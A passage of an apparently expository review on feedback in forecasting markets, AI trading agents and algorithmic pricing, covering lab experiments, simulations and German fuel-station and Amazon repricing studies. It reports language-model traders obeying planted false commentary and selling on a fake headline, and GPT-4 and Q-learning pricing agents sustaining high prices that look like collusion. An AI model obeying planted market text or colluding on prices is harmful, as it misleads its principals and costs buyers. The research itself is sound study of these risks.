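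Trend-following works in a similar way. Suppose everyone forecasts the last price plus b times its last change. In the self-fulfilling market, a small b brings the price to 60 sooner than full retraining would. The price swings around 60 if b is above 0.64, and the swings grow if b is above 1.05. At b = 1, a full swing up and down takes about 29 rounds, and the swings shrink by only 2.4% per round. In the self-defeating market, any b above 0.025 makes the swings grow, so a participant who tries to follow a trend soon sees the price jump the other way.

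Heemeijer and colleagues estimated each participant's forecasting rule from their 50 forecasts. One simple family of rules described about half the participants. In the self-defeating markets, most of these participants forecast a value between the last price and 60. In the self-fulfilling markets, most of them added part of the last price change to the last price, or to an average of that price and their last forecast.

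The researchers then simulated markets with these rules and swapped the rules between the two kinds of market. The trend-following rules made the self-defeating market diverge. The rules from the self-defeating markets brought the self-fulfilling market to 60 faster than its own participants' rules did, because they already contained 60, which people in a self-fulfilling market had little chance to learn.

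Trend-following may not explain all of the swings. When the self-fulfilling market was simulated with its own rules, the price approached 60 slowly but did not oscillate. Heemeijer and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the simulation and the experiment to mistakes, and several participants admitted to typing errors. In a group of six, someone who typed 600 instead of 60 would move the price by 86. Under self-fulfilling feedback, the others would then take the new price as their starting point.

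Hommes attributes the contrast between the markets to people switching to whichever rule has recently forecast best. In a computer model with four rules, a cautious rule that moves the forecast part of the way toward the last price reached a share of more than 90% in the self-defeating market within 20 rounds. In the self-fulfilling market, a strong trend-following rule had a share of more than 75% after 15 rounds. The model used the same settings as in an earlier experiment, which counts in its favor, but its builders chose the four rules partly by looking at how participants in these markets behaved.

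### Weaker and stronger feedback

In *Positive Expectations Feedback Experiments and Number Guessing Games*, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008) asked why the self-fulfilling markets settled so slowly when a closely related game settles within four or five rounds. In that game, players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, usually two-thirds. They know the formula, and only the closest guess wins a prize.

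Sonnemans and Tuinstra first kept the slope at 0.95 and paid €3 each round to the best forecaster alone. Prices still did not settle, even when the researchers also gave participants the formula, from which anyone could have calculated the equilibrium of 60. Many participants in these tournaments submitted absurd forecasts, such as 999, which pushed the price far from equilibrium, but the price was not converging quickly even before the first of these. Finally, the researchers reduced the slope to 0.67, kept the formula public and went back to paying for accuracy, and prices in all six groups settled quickly.

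This suggests that the strength of the feedback is the cause, although no group combined a public formula with ordinary pay at a slope of 0.95. Hommes's model also supports this explanation. If everyone used its strong trend rule (b = 1.3), the swings would grow by 11% a round at a slope of 0.95 and shrink by 7% a round at 0.67. A market can therefore meet the condition for retraining, which requires only a slope below one, and still be unstable when people extrapolate trends.

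Other experiments included feedback too strong for full retraining to converge. Hommes describes cobweb markets with six forecasters each, in which K near equilibrium was about −0.87 in one version and −7.7 in another.

| Combined influence K | Full retraining | People |
|---|---|---|
| +0.67 | 2% of the gap left after ten rounds | Settled quickly in all six groups |
| +0.95 | 61% left after ten rounds | Slow swings, mostly still unsettled at round 50 |
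| −0.87 | 25% left after ten rounds | Settled in about ten rounds |
| −0.95 | 61% left after ten rounds | Settled, mostly within ten rounds |
| −7.7 | Alternates between two prices | Irregular swings until the end |

Participants beat retraining most clearly at −0.95. A forecaster who moves only halfway to the last price would have 2% of the gap to equilibrium left after one round, and participants did something close to this without knowing the formula. At −7.7 they avoided the regular cycle, in which a forecaster makes the same mistake every second round, but they did not find the equilibrium. They could have found it by forecasting the average of all past prices, which converges in Hommes's simulation.

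At +0.95, whether the groups or full retraining did better depends on whether one values reaching a price of 60 quickly or converging to it. In six of the seven groups, the price passed through 60 between rounds 10 and 20, while full retraining from a price of 40 would still have been at least 7 short at round 20. But the price in those groups did not stop at 60, whereas full retraining would have kept approaching it.

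Self-defeating and self-fulfilling markets still behave differently when the equilibrium moves. In an experiment by Bao and others that Hommes describes, the equilibrium price fell from 56 to 41 and later rose to 62. The price in the self-defeating markets reached each new equilibrium within about six rounds. In the self-fulfilling markets, forecasts agreed again within four rounds, but the price remained away from the new equilibrium.

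### More forecasters, longer horizons and practice

With six participants, each forecast has a noticeable effect on the price. In a larger group, each person's effect shrinks and independent errors should cancel. *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* (Bao, Hennequin and colleagues, 2020) reports on self-fulfilling markets with 21 to 32 people. Large bubbles formed in six of the seven markets, and formed faster than in smaller groups. *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments* (Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans, 2018) compared groups of six with groups of about 100 and found both stable markets and large bubbles at each size. These results fit the mathematics, in which adding firms does not destabilize a market if they only divide up the same total influence. They also show that a larger group does not do much to stabilize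 the price if everyone extrapolates the same trend.

How far ahead people have to forecast matters more. None of the self-fulfilling groups in the 2003 experiment produced a runaway bubble. In an earlier design, participants had to forecast two rounds ahead, before they knew the current price. According to Sonnemans and Tuinstra, some prices in that design rose to almost 16 times the equilibrium value when forecasts had no ceiling. Much longer horizons may have the opposite effect. *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, by Evans, Hommes and colleagues, presents a theory in which forecasting further ahead weakens the feedback and so reduces volatility. The short-horizon markets in their laboratory behaved as the theory predicted.

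Experience does not reliably eliminate bubbles, according to two experiments, one with trading and one with forecasting alone, in Kopányi-Peuker and Weber's *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* (2018). Outside information may be more effective. In the final version of the large-group study, Kopányi-Peuker, Hommes and Sonnemans report that sending some participants news that the asset was overpriced could break a bubble.

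### Language models in the same task

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, gave the 2003 task to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions they queried in March and April 2024. Six copies of a model forecast the price for 50 rounds under the same two rules. Each copy received nearly the same instructions as the human participants, saw all past prices, and explained its reasoning before giving a number.

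The models reproduced the broad human pattern if they also had access to their reasoning from at least the last three rounds. Under self-defeating feedback, GPT-4 settled in 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 in about 25, with swings that sometimes grew before they shrank. Under self-fulfilling feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings and did not settle, while GPT-4 quickly reached a steady price slightly above 60. Such a price can last because small forecast errors are enough to sustain it. Forecasts only 0.25 too high, half the standard deviation of the noise, would hold the price at 65. When GPT-4 had access to only its last round of reasoning, it did not settle under either kind of feedback.

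The trend coefficient b averaged 0.67 for people under self-fulfilling feedback and zero under self-defeating feedback. GPT-4 came close to both figures. Under self-fulfilling feedback, GPT-3.5 extrapolated more strongly than people did. Copies of the same model differed less from one another than people did. In one GPT-3.5 bubble, the price stopped rising when a copy lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though its written reasoning predicted a further rise. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower forecast to the randomness they had set in the model's output.

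These models are now several generations old, and their results may not carry over to current ones. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) compared models' forecasts of a series that the forecasts could not affect. Large models, including GPT-4, estimated the persistence of movements quite accurately at short horizons, while smaller models overestimated it, as people do. A model that forecasts well when it cannot move the price might still join a bubble, since following the trend is nearly the best forecast while the bubble lasts.

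### Distance from real markets

The laboratory markets were much simpler than the ones firms face. The price followed one fixed and usually linear rule, everyone updated at the same time, and nobody entered or left. Participants also knew from the start whether a higher forecast would raise or lower the price, which a firm may have to work out from its own data. They were mostly students, and those in the 2003 experiment could earn at most €25.

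Participants had no capital at stake either. A forecaster who joined a bubble lost a few cents when it burst, while an investor who had bought at the top could be ruined. Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz found in *Bubble Formation and (In)efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments* that prices strayed further from equilibrium when participants chose how much to buy or sell than when they only forecast. In some markets the price reached three times its equilibrium value. But these participants weren't risking their own savings either, and they could not go bankrupt and drop out of the market, as an overextended fund can.

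## Simulated markets with AI agents

In the forecasting experiments, GPT-4 only forecast a price, and a fixed rule turned the forecast into trades. Researchers have since built simulated markets where AI agents place orders or set prices themselves. Some of these agents learn from the market. A pricing algorithm, for example, may update its estimates after every sale, so its later prices depend on data that it and its rivals produced, as they do when firms retrain their models. Language-model agents usually have fixed parameters throughout the simulation, and their behavior changes only because their prompts contain new prices and a record of their past decisions. A market of such agents can still be unstable, since each reacts to prices that the others have moved. But because nobody retrains the models, these simulations can't show whether retraining converges.

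### The error that more traders can't remove

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked whether a market can get worse as the models trading in it get better. They split each trade into two parts. Let G be the gap between an asset's true value and its current price. Trader i's action, positive for buying and negative for selling, is

aᵢ = λᵢG + rᵢ.

The corrective part, λᵢG, pushes the price toward the true value, and λᵢ measures how strongly the trader responds to the gap, G. The remainder, rᵢ, covers the rest of the trade, such as a reaction to a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash. If an asset is worth $120 and costs $100, the gap is $20. When a trader with a λᵢ of 0.5 buys 13 units, 10 are corrective and 3 are the remainder. The remainder can also include sensible decisions, such as a reasonable response to an analyst's report.

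The price moves with the average action, so the remainders matter only through their average. Suppose there are N traders, each remainder has variance σ², and the average correlation between two traders' remainders is ρ. The variance of their sum is Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as traders enter the market, but the second doesn't depend on N, so the variance can't fall below ρσ², which Ross and colleagues call the floor. For the same reason, the average estimate of the 100 merger traders was still off by 9.5 points when they had all missed the same thing.

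The floor also limits how close the price can stay to the true value. If the price moves by exactly the average action, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − λ and then adds a new error from the remainders, where λ is now the average over traders. If these errors are independent from round to round, the gap's long-run variance is the average remainder's variance divided by λ(2 − λ), which makes it a third larger when λ is 0.5. The gap is even larger if the same misreading persists for several rounds.

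### Do better models make the same errors?

To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario and fitted a line relating that model's trades to the gap. They then calculated the correlation between the residuals for each of the 21 pairs of models.

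Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. The measure of general capability was either an exam of knowledge and reasoning or ratings from users who compared models' answers. Exam scores, together with whether the two models came from the same company, accounted for 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs. User ratings accounted for 48%. Coming from the same company made no significant difference.

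The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and the floor, below which averaging more models could not reduce it, was 0.010. These figures imply an average correlation of about 0.48 between the models' remainders. Averaging eight models would reduce the variance to 0.0114, compared with 0.0026 if their remainders were independent. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would reduce it only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

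Other studies have found that language models tend to err together. Ross and colleagues cite two of them. Kim and others compared more than 350 models and found that they agreed on roughly 60% of incorrect answers, and Goel and others found that such agreement rose with capability. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) mention a prediction market in which ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the formula for the average, that implies a correlation of about 0.68.

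The evidence that capability drives the correlation in trading is weaker than the regression makes it appear. The study has only seven models, and each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, as a standard significance test assumes. If the weakest model answered erratically, it alone would produce six pairs with low average capability and low correlation. One could instead test the link by shuffling the capability scores among the models many times and counting how often chance produces one as strong.

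The evidence for the finding about companies is even weaker. The list of capability scores contains eight models, two from each of four companies. The panel omitted one model, and whichever it was, only three of the 21 pairs could have come from the same company. A sizable effect of shared training could easily go unnoticed in so few pairs, so the result is weak evidence that buying models from different companies won't help.

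A rising correlation also doesn't necessarily raise the floor, which is the correlation times the variance. Better models may have smaller remainders, and so a lower variance. If weak models have a correlation of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05, and strong ones have 0.5 and 0.02, the floor is 0.010 in both cases. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only if the correlation grows faster than the variance falls. Their regression shows that the correlation rises with capability, but it does not test whether the floor does.

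### Accurate signals and false commentary

Ross and colleagues then let language models trade an asset in a simulated market. In each run, copies of one model traded alongside *noise traders*, who bought and sold at random. A run lasted 100 rounds, and the asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and dropped to 90 in round 66. The models received the price, their cash and holdings, and a noisy signal of the true value. A market maker filled every order, and the price then moved in proportion to net purchases per trader.

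For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as copies of the model replaced noise traders. Each setting was run five times. When only language models traded, the average distance between price and value, called the tracking error, was lowest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (1.33), followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.69), and highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2.10), the most capable of the three. Gemini traded most aggressively on the gap between price and value, with a λ of 1.51, and Sonnet least aggressively, with a λ of 1.15.

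That ranking depends on the price rule. If net purchases of one unit per trader move the price by δ, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − δλ. More aggressive trading (a higher λ) closes the gap faster as long as δλ is below one. When δλ is above one, the price overshoots, and when it is above two, the swings grow, as they did among self-defeating firms that took too large a step. Gemini's aggressive trading could therefore be a disadvantage in a market where small orders move the price a lot.

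In the next experiment, every model also received eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, the models still tracked the value better than noise traders alone did. But when all eight pieces falsely claimed that the value signal was 25–30% too high, the tracking error rose steeply with the models' share of the market. The error in a market of only models was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders.

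With generic commentary, all the models' orders were in the right direction. With false commentary, the share fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, and the models pushed the price away from the value. Adding traders did not average out the error because they had all read the same text.

However, the false commentary also instructed the models to trade on the lower estimate. A model that obeyed completely would have aimed for a price of about 77 to 80 when the asset was worth 100. The experiment therefore measures obedience to a shared instruction as well as shared errors of reasoning, and a group of people given the same instruction might also have followed it. Each setting had only three runs, but a fivefold increase is too large to attribute to the small number of runs. Smaller differences, such as those between models in how much the false commentary raised volatility,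 are less certain.

The market runs also don't test the claimed link between capability and risk. Each run used copies of a single model, so the agents would have been highly correlated whatever their capability. The researchers varied the models' share of the market but not the number of traders. No agent retrained after trading on bad advice. Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the study, was well behind the best models available when the paper appeared. Newer models might be harder to mislead, or might follow a plausible argument more consistently.

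Wang and Saxena recorded how three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, traded a single position, then filled a simulated market with agents that decided in the same way. All three models sold their entire holding after one fake headline. With 400 such agents, the headline crashed the price in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived in the same decision cycle. In 300 runs, the headline never triggered the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks.

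When there was no headline, 400 agents using a model that sold when prices fell turned a 9.2% drop, the size of the 2010 flash crash, into a 17.3% drop. This feedback is self-fulfilling because each sale lowers the price and prompts more sales. Automatic halts and strict loss limits that operated outside the model removed both effects. But the simulation assumed that hundreds of agents would decide alike. Actual customers might give their agents different instructions, holdings and news sources, and the simulation did not measure how correlated the agents' decisions would then be.

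### When models have to bargain

In Ross and colleagues' market, a trader could always buy or sell at the market maker's price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), models had to find someone to trade with in a *double auction*. Buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade occurs when someone accepts the best offer on the other side. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people in such a market soon trade near the equilibrium price, even though none of them knows what it is.

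The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each trader knew only its own price limit, which was the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. The limits were between $0.75 and $3.25 and implied an equilibrium of six trades at $2.00. The researchers ran the five-round market ten times with each of three models and compared the averages with one of Smith's human sessions. They measured price dispersion as the standard deviation of trade prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

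| Traders | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

None of the models converged fully, and only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three, improved steadily, as the human traders did. Struski and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result because they did not design the experiment to isolate the effect of model size.

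The main problem was haggling. Most models improved on the best offer by one cent at a time, which keeps almost all of the potential profit but risks leaving the trader without a deal. GPT-5.4 usually waited until the bid and ask had nearly met. A round allowed at most 300 turns, or about 14 per trader. Closing a one-dollar gap in one-cent steps takes 100 successful offers, so GPT-5.4 would probably have completed more trades with more turns. Struski and colleagues respond that slowness is itself a problem, because the market misses possible gains until it reaches equilibrium.

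GPT-5.4 agents also gave up profit in their opening offers. If a seller made the first offer, buyers almost always replied by bidding the most they could pay, and sellers likewise asked for the least they could accept when a buyer went first. These offers left them no profit, although they could have started with a more ambitious offer and revised it later. The first offer in a session could therefore influence what many traders earned.

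### Ignoring other traders

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested whether AI models follow the crowd. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act one at a time, and each sees all earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Traders herd when they trade with the majority regardless of their private signal.

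In one version, everyone knows that all the traders have signals, so the price fully reflects past trades and following the crowd is never profitable. People herded in about 5% of their decisions, and the models never did. The models bought on good signals and sold on bad ones 61% of the time, compared with 46% for people.

In the other version, the asset's value has only a 15% chance of having changed, and traders receive signals only if it has. The market maker treats most trades as random, so the price adjusts slowly. A trader who has received a signal knows that earlier traders probably had signals too, and can profit by copying their trades. The models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions and still never herded, while people followed theirs 51% of the time and herded in about 6% of decisions.

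The models' restraint in the second version was a mistake. In one case, the previous traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal to value the asset, at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. But each purchase multiplied the odds of a high value by about 2.26, so three more purchases than sales raised the odds from even to about 11.5 to 1. Taking those trades into account, the asset was worth 96 on a good signal and 83 on a bad one, so the right decision was to buy in either case.

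When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions and raised their average expected payoff from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Hansen and Lee then simulated longer markets using these behaviors. Prices usually reached the true value faster when traders herded profitably, but in a few runs the early signals were wrong and everyone followed them, so the average error never disappeared. A firm that trains its model to make the best use of other traders' information could bring back the herding that the original models avoided.

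The models were also sensitive to labels. When green meant bad news and red meant good news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded in the wrong direction every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of the four models in this experiment, handled the reversed colors correctly. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025.

These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because traders can think alike without copying one another. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate private signal, so traders who ignored one another contributed independent information and their errors tended to cancel. Ross and colleagues gave everyone the same commentary, so traders could make the same mistake without looking at one another, and a test for herding would miss that correlation.

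The double auction failed for a different reason. Its traders had no signal of a common value and no market maker to take the other side of every trade, so they had to find a price by bargaining. Models may be bad at this even if they respond well to a known gap between price and value.

Models can also herd much more than people in other tasks. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had populations of 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs from their titles and lyrics. When agents saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, the totals moved away from what the same model chose without that information. When the songs appeared in random order, this shift averaged about nine times the size of the shift in a similar experiment with people. When the most popular songs came first, it averaged about four times the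 size. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and chose which to download.

An asset's price rises as it becomes popular, which gives traders a reason to stop buying, but no rising price discourages recommending a popular song. Hansen and Lee's models also knew exactly how reliable their own signals were and could use this in a calculation, which isn't possible for a song. More capable models were less influenced by the counts, although Ross and colleagues found that more capable models were more alike. These findings can both be true if more capable models rely more on their own reasoning and that reasoning is more similar across models.

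Studies that let models trade an asset with dividends also disagree. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that prices stayed near the asset's value and that models' final wealth varied less than people's. The model traders knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, from which they could calculate the value. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that model traders extrapolated past price changes and tended to sell winners and keep losers, as human investors do. It also found that prompts could easily change these patterns, which may explain some of the disagreement.

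Mixing models doesn't guarantee stability. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) found in *Machine Spirits* that some advanced models in a forecasting-only market switched to following trends when other agents did, which could raise their profits but also make prices more volatile. But prompts to herd may have little effect. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) told some agents to favor the majority's trading style, and this significantly changed how they switched styles in only one of four models. Those agents traded at recorded 2024 prices, so their orders could not move the market.

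### Algorithms that learn to charge more

Pricing experiments have a longer history of agents that learn. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied competing sellers that used *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices that it and its rivals charged last time. After each round, it moves the entry for the price it charged part of the way toward

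this round's profit + δ × (the best estimate available in the new situation),

where δ is the weight on future profit. At first, the seller often tries prices at random. Over time, it experiments less and charges whatever price has the highest estimate.

The sellers had no information about demand and could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. With two sellers, profits were typically 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Each seller had learned to avoid undercutting because it reduced later profits.

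This took hundreds of thousands of rounds in an unchanging market. A firm that changed its price every hour would need 57 years to complete half a million rounds. The result also depends on how the algorithm learns. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022), sellers that updated only the estimate for the price they had charged reached high prices, while sellers that also worked out what every other price would have earned reached prices close to the competitive level. So high prices can persist because a seller has too little information about the alternatives.

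Similar outcomes can arise in trading. Hansen and Lee (2025), in the first version of their paper, cite simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which algorithms that learned by trial and error coordinated their trades and earned profits above the competitive level. Hansen and Lee distinguish this collusion, which they treat as deliberate coordination, from herding, in which traders only imitate one another.

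Language models can reach high prices much sooner. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and profits, and wrote plans and notes to read in later rounds. Their parameters did not change, so they learned only from this record. They soon charged more than the competitive price, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how much more. The researchers analyzed and altered the agents' written plans, and found that concerns in them about starting a price war helped keep prices high.

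Struski and colleagues object to treating high prices among language models as proof of collusion. That inference is sound only if models would reach the competitive price without colluding, and the models in their double auctions often didn't. GPT-5.4 mini's average price was above $2.00 in all five rounds. Other researchers have read one-cent price cuts as a sign of collusion, but the haggling models made such cuts too. The objection is strongest against studies whose only evidence is the price. It is weaker against Calvano and colleagues, who tested for retaliation by forcing a price cut, and against Fish and colleagues, who also looked at the agents' reasons.

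### Demand models that leave out rivals

Firms can also reach high prices without retaliating, or even knowing that they have rivals. In the two-seller pricing example, suppose each seller's demand is

q = 12 − p + 0.5p′,

where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's. Earlier, each retraining seller treated demand as fixed. Now suppose each fits a straight line to its past prices and demand, uses the line to predict how demand will respond to its price, and leaves its rival's price out.

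The fitted line depends on how the two prices moved together in the data. Let r be the average increase in the rival's price when the seller's own price was one unit higher. The seller then lost one unit of demand directly and gained 0.5r units from the change in the rival's price, so the estimated slope is −1 + 0.5r. If r is positive, the seller underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone.

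If r is the same for both sellers and stays constant, the price at which neither wants to change is 12/(3.5 − 0.5r).

| r | Estimated slope | Price | Payoff per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | 3.00 | 22.50 |
| 0 | −1 | 3.43 | 23.51 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 3.69 | 23.86 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 4.00 | 24.00 |

When the prices are uncorrelated, the slope is correct and the sellers reach the Nash equilibrium. When the prices move together perfectly, the sellers charge the price that maximizes their joint payoff.

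*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) examines a common hope in revenue management that a model that leaves out rivals still accounts for them implicitly, because its data come from a competitive market. This works if each seller knows the correct slope of its demand line and re-estimates only the constant. The constant then absorbs the effect of the rival's latest price, and prices converge to the Nash equilibrium. But if the sellers estimate both the slope and the constant, prices can settle at many levels, depending on where they start.

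For example, suppose both sellers first charge 2 and then 3. Each sees demand of 11 and then 10.5, and fits the line 12 − 0.5p. Using this line, each seller chooses a price of 4 and predicts demand of 10. Demand is exactly 10, as both models predicted, so neither seller changes its price again.

Karsten Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, showed how learning algorithms can lead independent sellers to change their prices in step. Each seller's algorithm scores a price by its average profit so far, plus a bonus if the price has rarely been tried, and picks the price with the highest score. The bonus makes the algorithm experiment. When demand has almost no noise, two sellers with the same algorithm see similar profits and so tend to try the same prices at the same time, but with a lot of noise their experiments fall out of step.

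In the two-seller example, suppose each seller chooses between prices of 3.43 and 4. If they always test the same price at the same time, each earns 23.51 at the low price and 24.00 at the high one, so both algorithms choose 4. If the rival is instead equally likely to charge either price, whatever the seller charges, the low price earns 24.00 on average and the high price 23.43, so both choose 3.43. Hansen, Misra and Pai found this pattern in their simulations, where prices ended up near the Nash equilibrium when experiments were noisy and could reach the joint monopoly level when they were informative. More informative experiments can therefore make a firm's estimate of the effect of its own price less accurate.

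Their result requires sellers to use similar algorithms and to experiment at similar times. Firms that buy the same pricing software might meet both conditions. Forecast errors would not reveal the problem, because a seller whose price has always moved with its rival's can predict demand perfectly. In the example, each seller's model fits all three observations exactly and predicts demand of 10.29 at a price of 3.43. A seller that cut its price to 3.43 while its rival stayed at 4 would instead sell 10.57 units and earn 24.49, more than it earns at 4.

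## Field studies of pricing algorithms

Firms rarely reveal what pricing software they use, so researchers studying real markets usually don't know which algorithms are present, as they would in a simulation. They have to infer the software's effects from prices. A price pattern may appear because algorithms are learning from data that their own prices have shaped, which is performative feedback. But the same pattern may appear because firms chose a strategy that produces it, or because their costs all changed at once.

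### Gas stations in Germany

Since 2013, German gas stations have had to report every price change to a public database, and drivers can compare the prices on their phones. According to the trade press, software that sets prices by machine learning became widely available to these stations in mid-2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used prices from 2016 to 2018 to study whether the software raised stations' margins, meaning the pump price minus tax and the wholesale price of fuel.

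Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station behaved. They tracked how often it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded when a rival changed its price. For each measure, they looked for a break, the week that best divided the station's record into "before" and "after". They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. This identified 3,323 of 16,027 stations as adopters, and more than half of these adopters changed in the spring or summer of 2017. At stations with a break in the number of price changes, the average rose from six price changes a day to nine.

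Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competition, so a simple comparison with other stations could be misleading. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, but it probably doesn't base that decision on conditions at any one station.

| Where stations adopted | Change in average margin (cents per liter) | Two standard errors either side |
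|---|---|---|
| Only station in its ZIP code | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Station with rivals in its ZIP code | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Two-station market, one adopted | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two-station market, both adopted | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Both adopted, first six months | +0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Both adopted, months 7 to 12 | +1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Both adopted, after a year | +3.9 | 0.3 to 7.5 |

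The increase of 3.2 cents is about 38% of the usual margin. A common cost shock is an unlikely explanation, because the margin already excludes the wholesale price and the study compared markets in the same months. It is also unlikely that brands simply raised prices everywhere when they introduced the software, because that should also have raised margins at monopoly stations and in markets where only one of the two stations adopted it.

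The size of the increase is uncertain because only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets had two adopters by the end of 2018. The monopoly estimate is also too imprecise to show by itself that competition matters, since 0.3 and 0.9 differ by little more than one standard error.

The researchers later revised how they identified adoption. They added stations' responses to oil prices and weather as signs of it, and stopped using the size of price changes. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that under the revised method, adoption raised margins by about 15% overall, and by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all of them adopted. In the version published in 2024, Assad and colleagues again found no increase in these small markets unless every station adopted.

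The software could have raised margins either because it failed to learn how to compete or because it learned that undercutting a rival doesn't pay. Assad and colleagues reason that a failure to learn would raise margins at once, while learning not to undercut would take long training, so they take the delay of about a year as evidence that the software learned not to undercut. But sellers whose demand models leave out rivals could also raise prices gradually, as they refit their models to data in which prices moved together. The estimates of 0.6, 1.2 and 3.9 cents are also compatible with a steady climb that began soon after adoption.

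The stations' reactions to each other are better evidence. When both stations had adopted algorithms, each was 18 percentage points more likely to match a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to match an increase. Adopters were defined partly by their faster reactions, but that doesn't explain why they reacted differently to cuts and increases. In markets without adopters, the station that usually charged more had undercut the other on about 10% of days. After both adopted, this practically stopped. A station gains few customers by cutting its price if its rival matches every cut within minutes, much as Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers lost profit when they undercut.

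It is less clear whether retraining produced this behavior. The Danish supplier a2i Systems has described an algorithm that collects data on prices, sales, traffic and weather, fits a neural network to predict results, sets prices, and then repeats the process with the new data. Such retraining would produce performative feedback. A trade magazine had reported that a2i was active in Germany, but a2i told the researchers that it never had been, and they could not observe what software the stations used. A station could also have followed a programmed rule to match price cuts, though such a rule should have taken effect sooner. The researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any brand or software company.

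Where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, pump prices rose by about 4 cents per liter, or €2 for a 50-liter tank. A market that converges to such prices is mathematically stable but bad for buyers. The data end in December 2018, too early to tell whether margins had stopped rising.

### Amazon sellers who undercut and reset

Several merchants often sell the same product on Amazon, and about 83% of purchases go through the Buybox, the part of the page with the "Add to Cart" button. Amazon usually gives the Buybox to the cheapest offer. Many merchants hire a repricing company, whose software detects a rival's price change within seconds and responds by a fixed rule. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studies one such company's records, which contain 1.3 billion notices of price changes between August 2018 and March 2020.

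Most of the rules either undercut or reset. An undercutting rule sets a price slightly below the cheapest rival's, down to a minimum the merchant has chosen. A resetting rule does the same until it reaches its minimum, then jumps to a preset maximum. Merchants who began using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%, so buyers benefited at first. But two merchants who both undercut will soon drive each other's prices down to their minimums. A merchant who resets hopes that the undercutting rival will follow the price back up.

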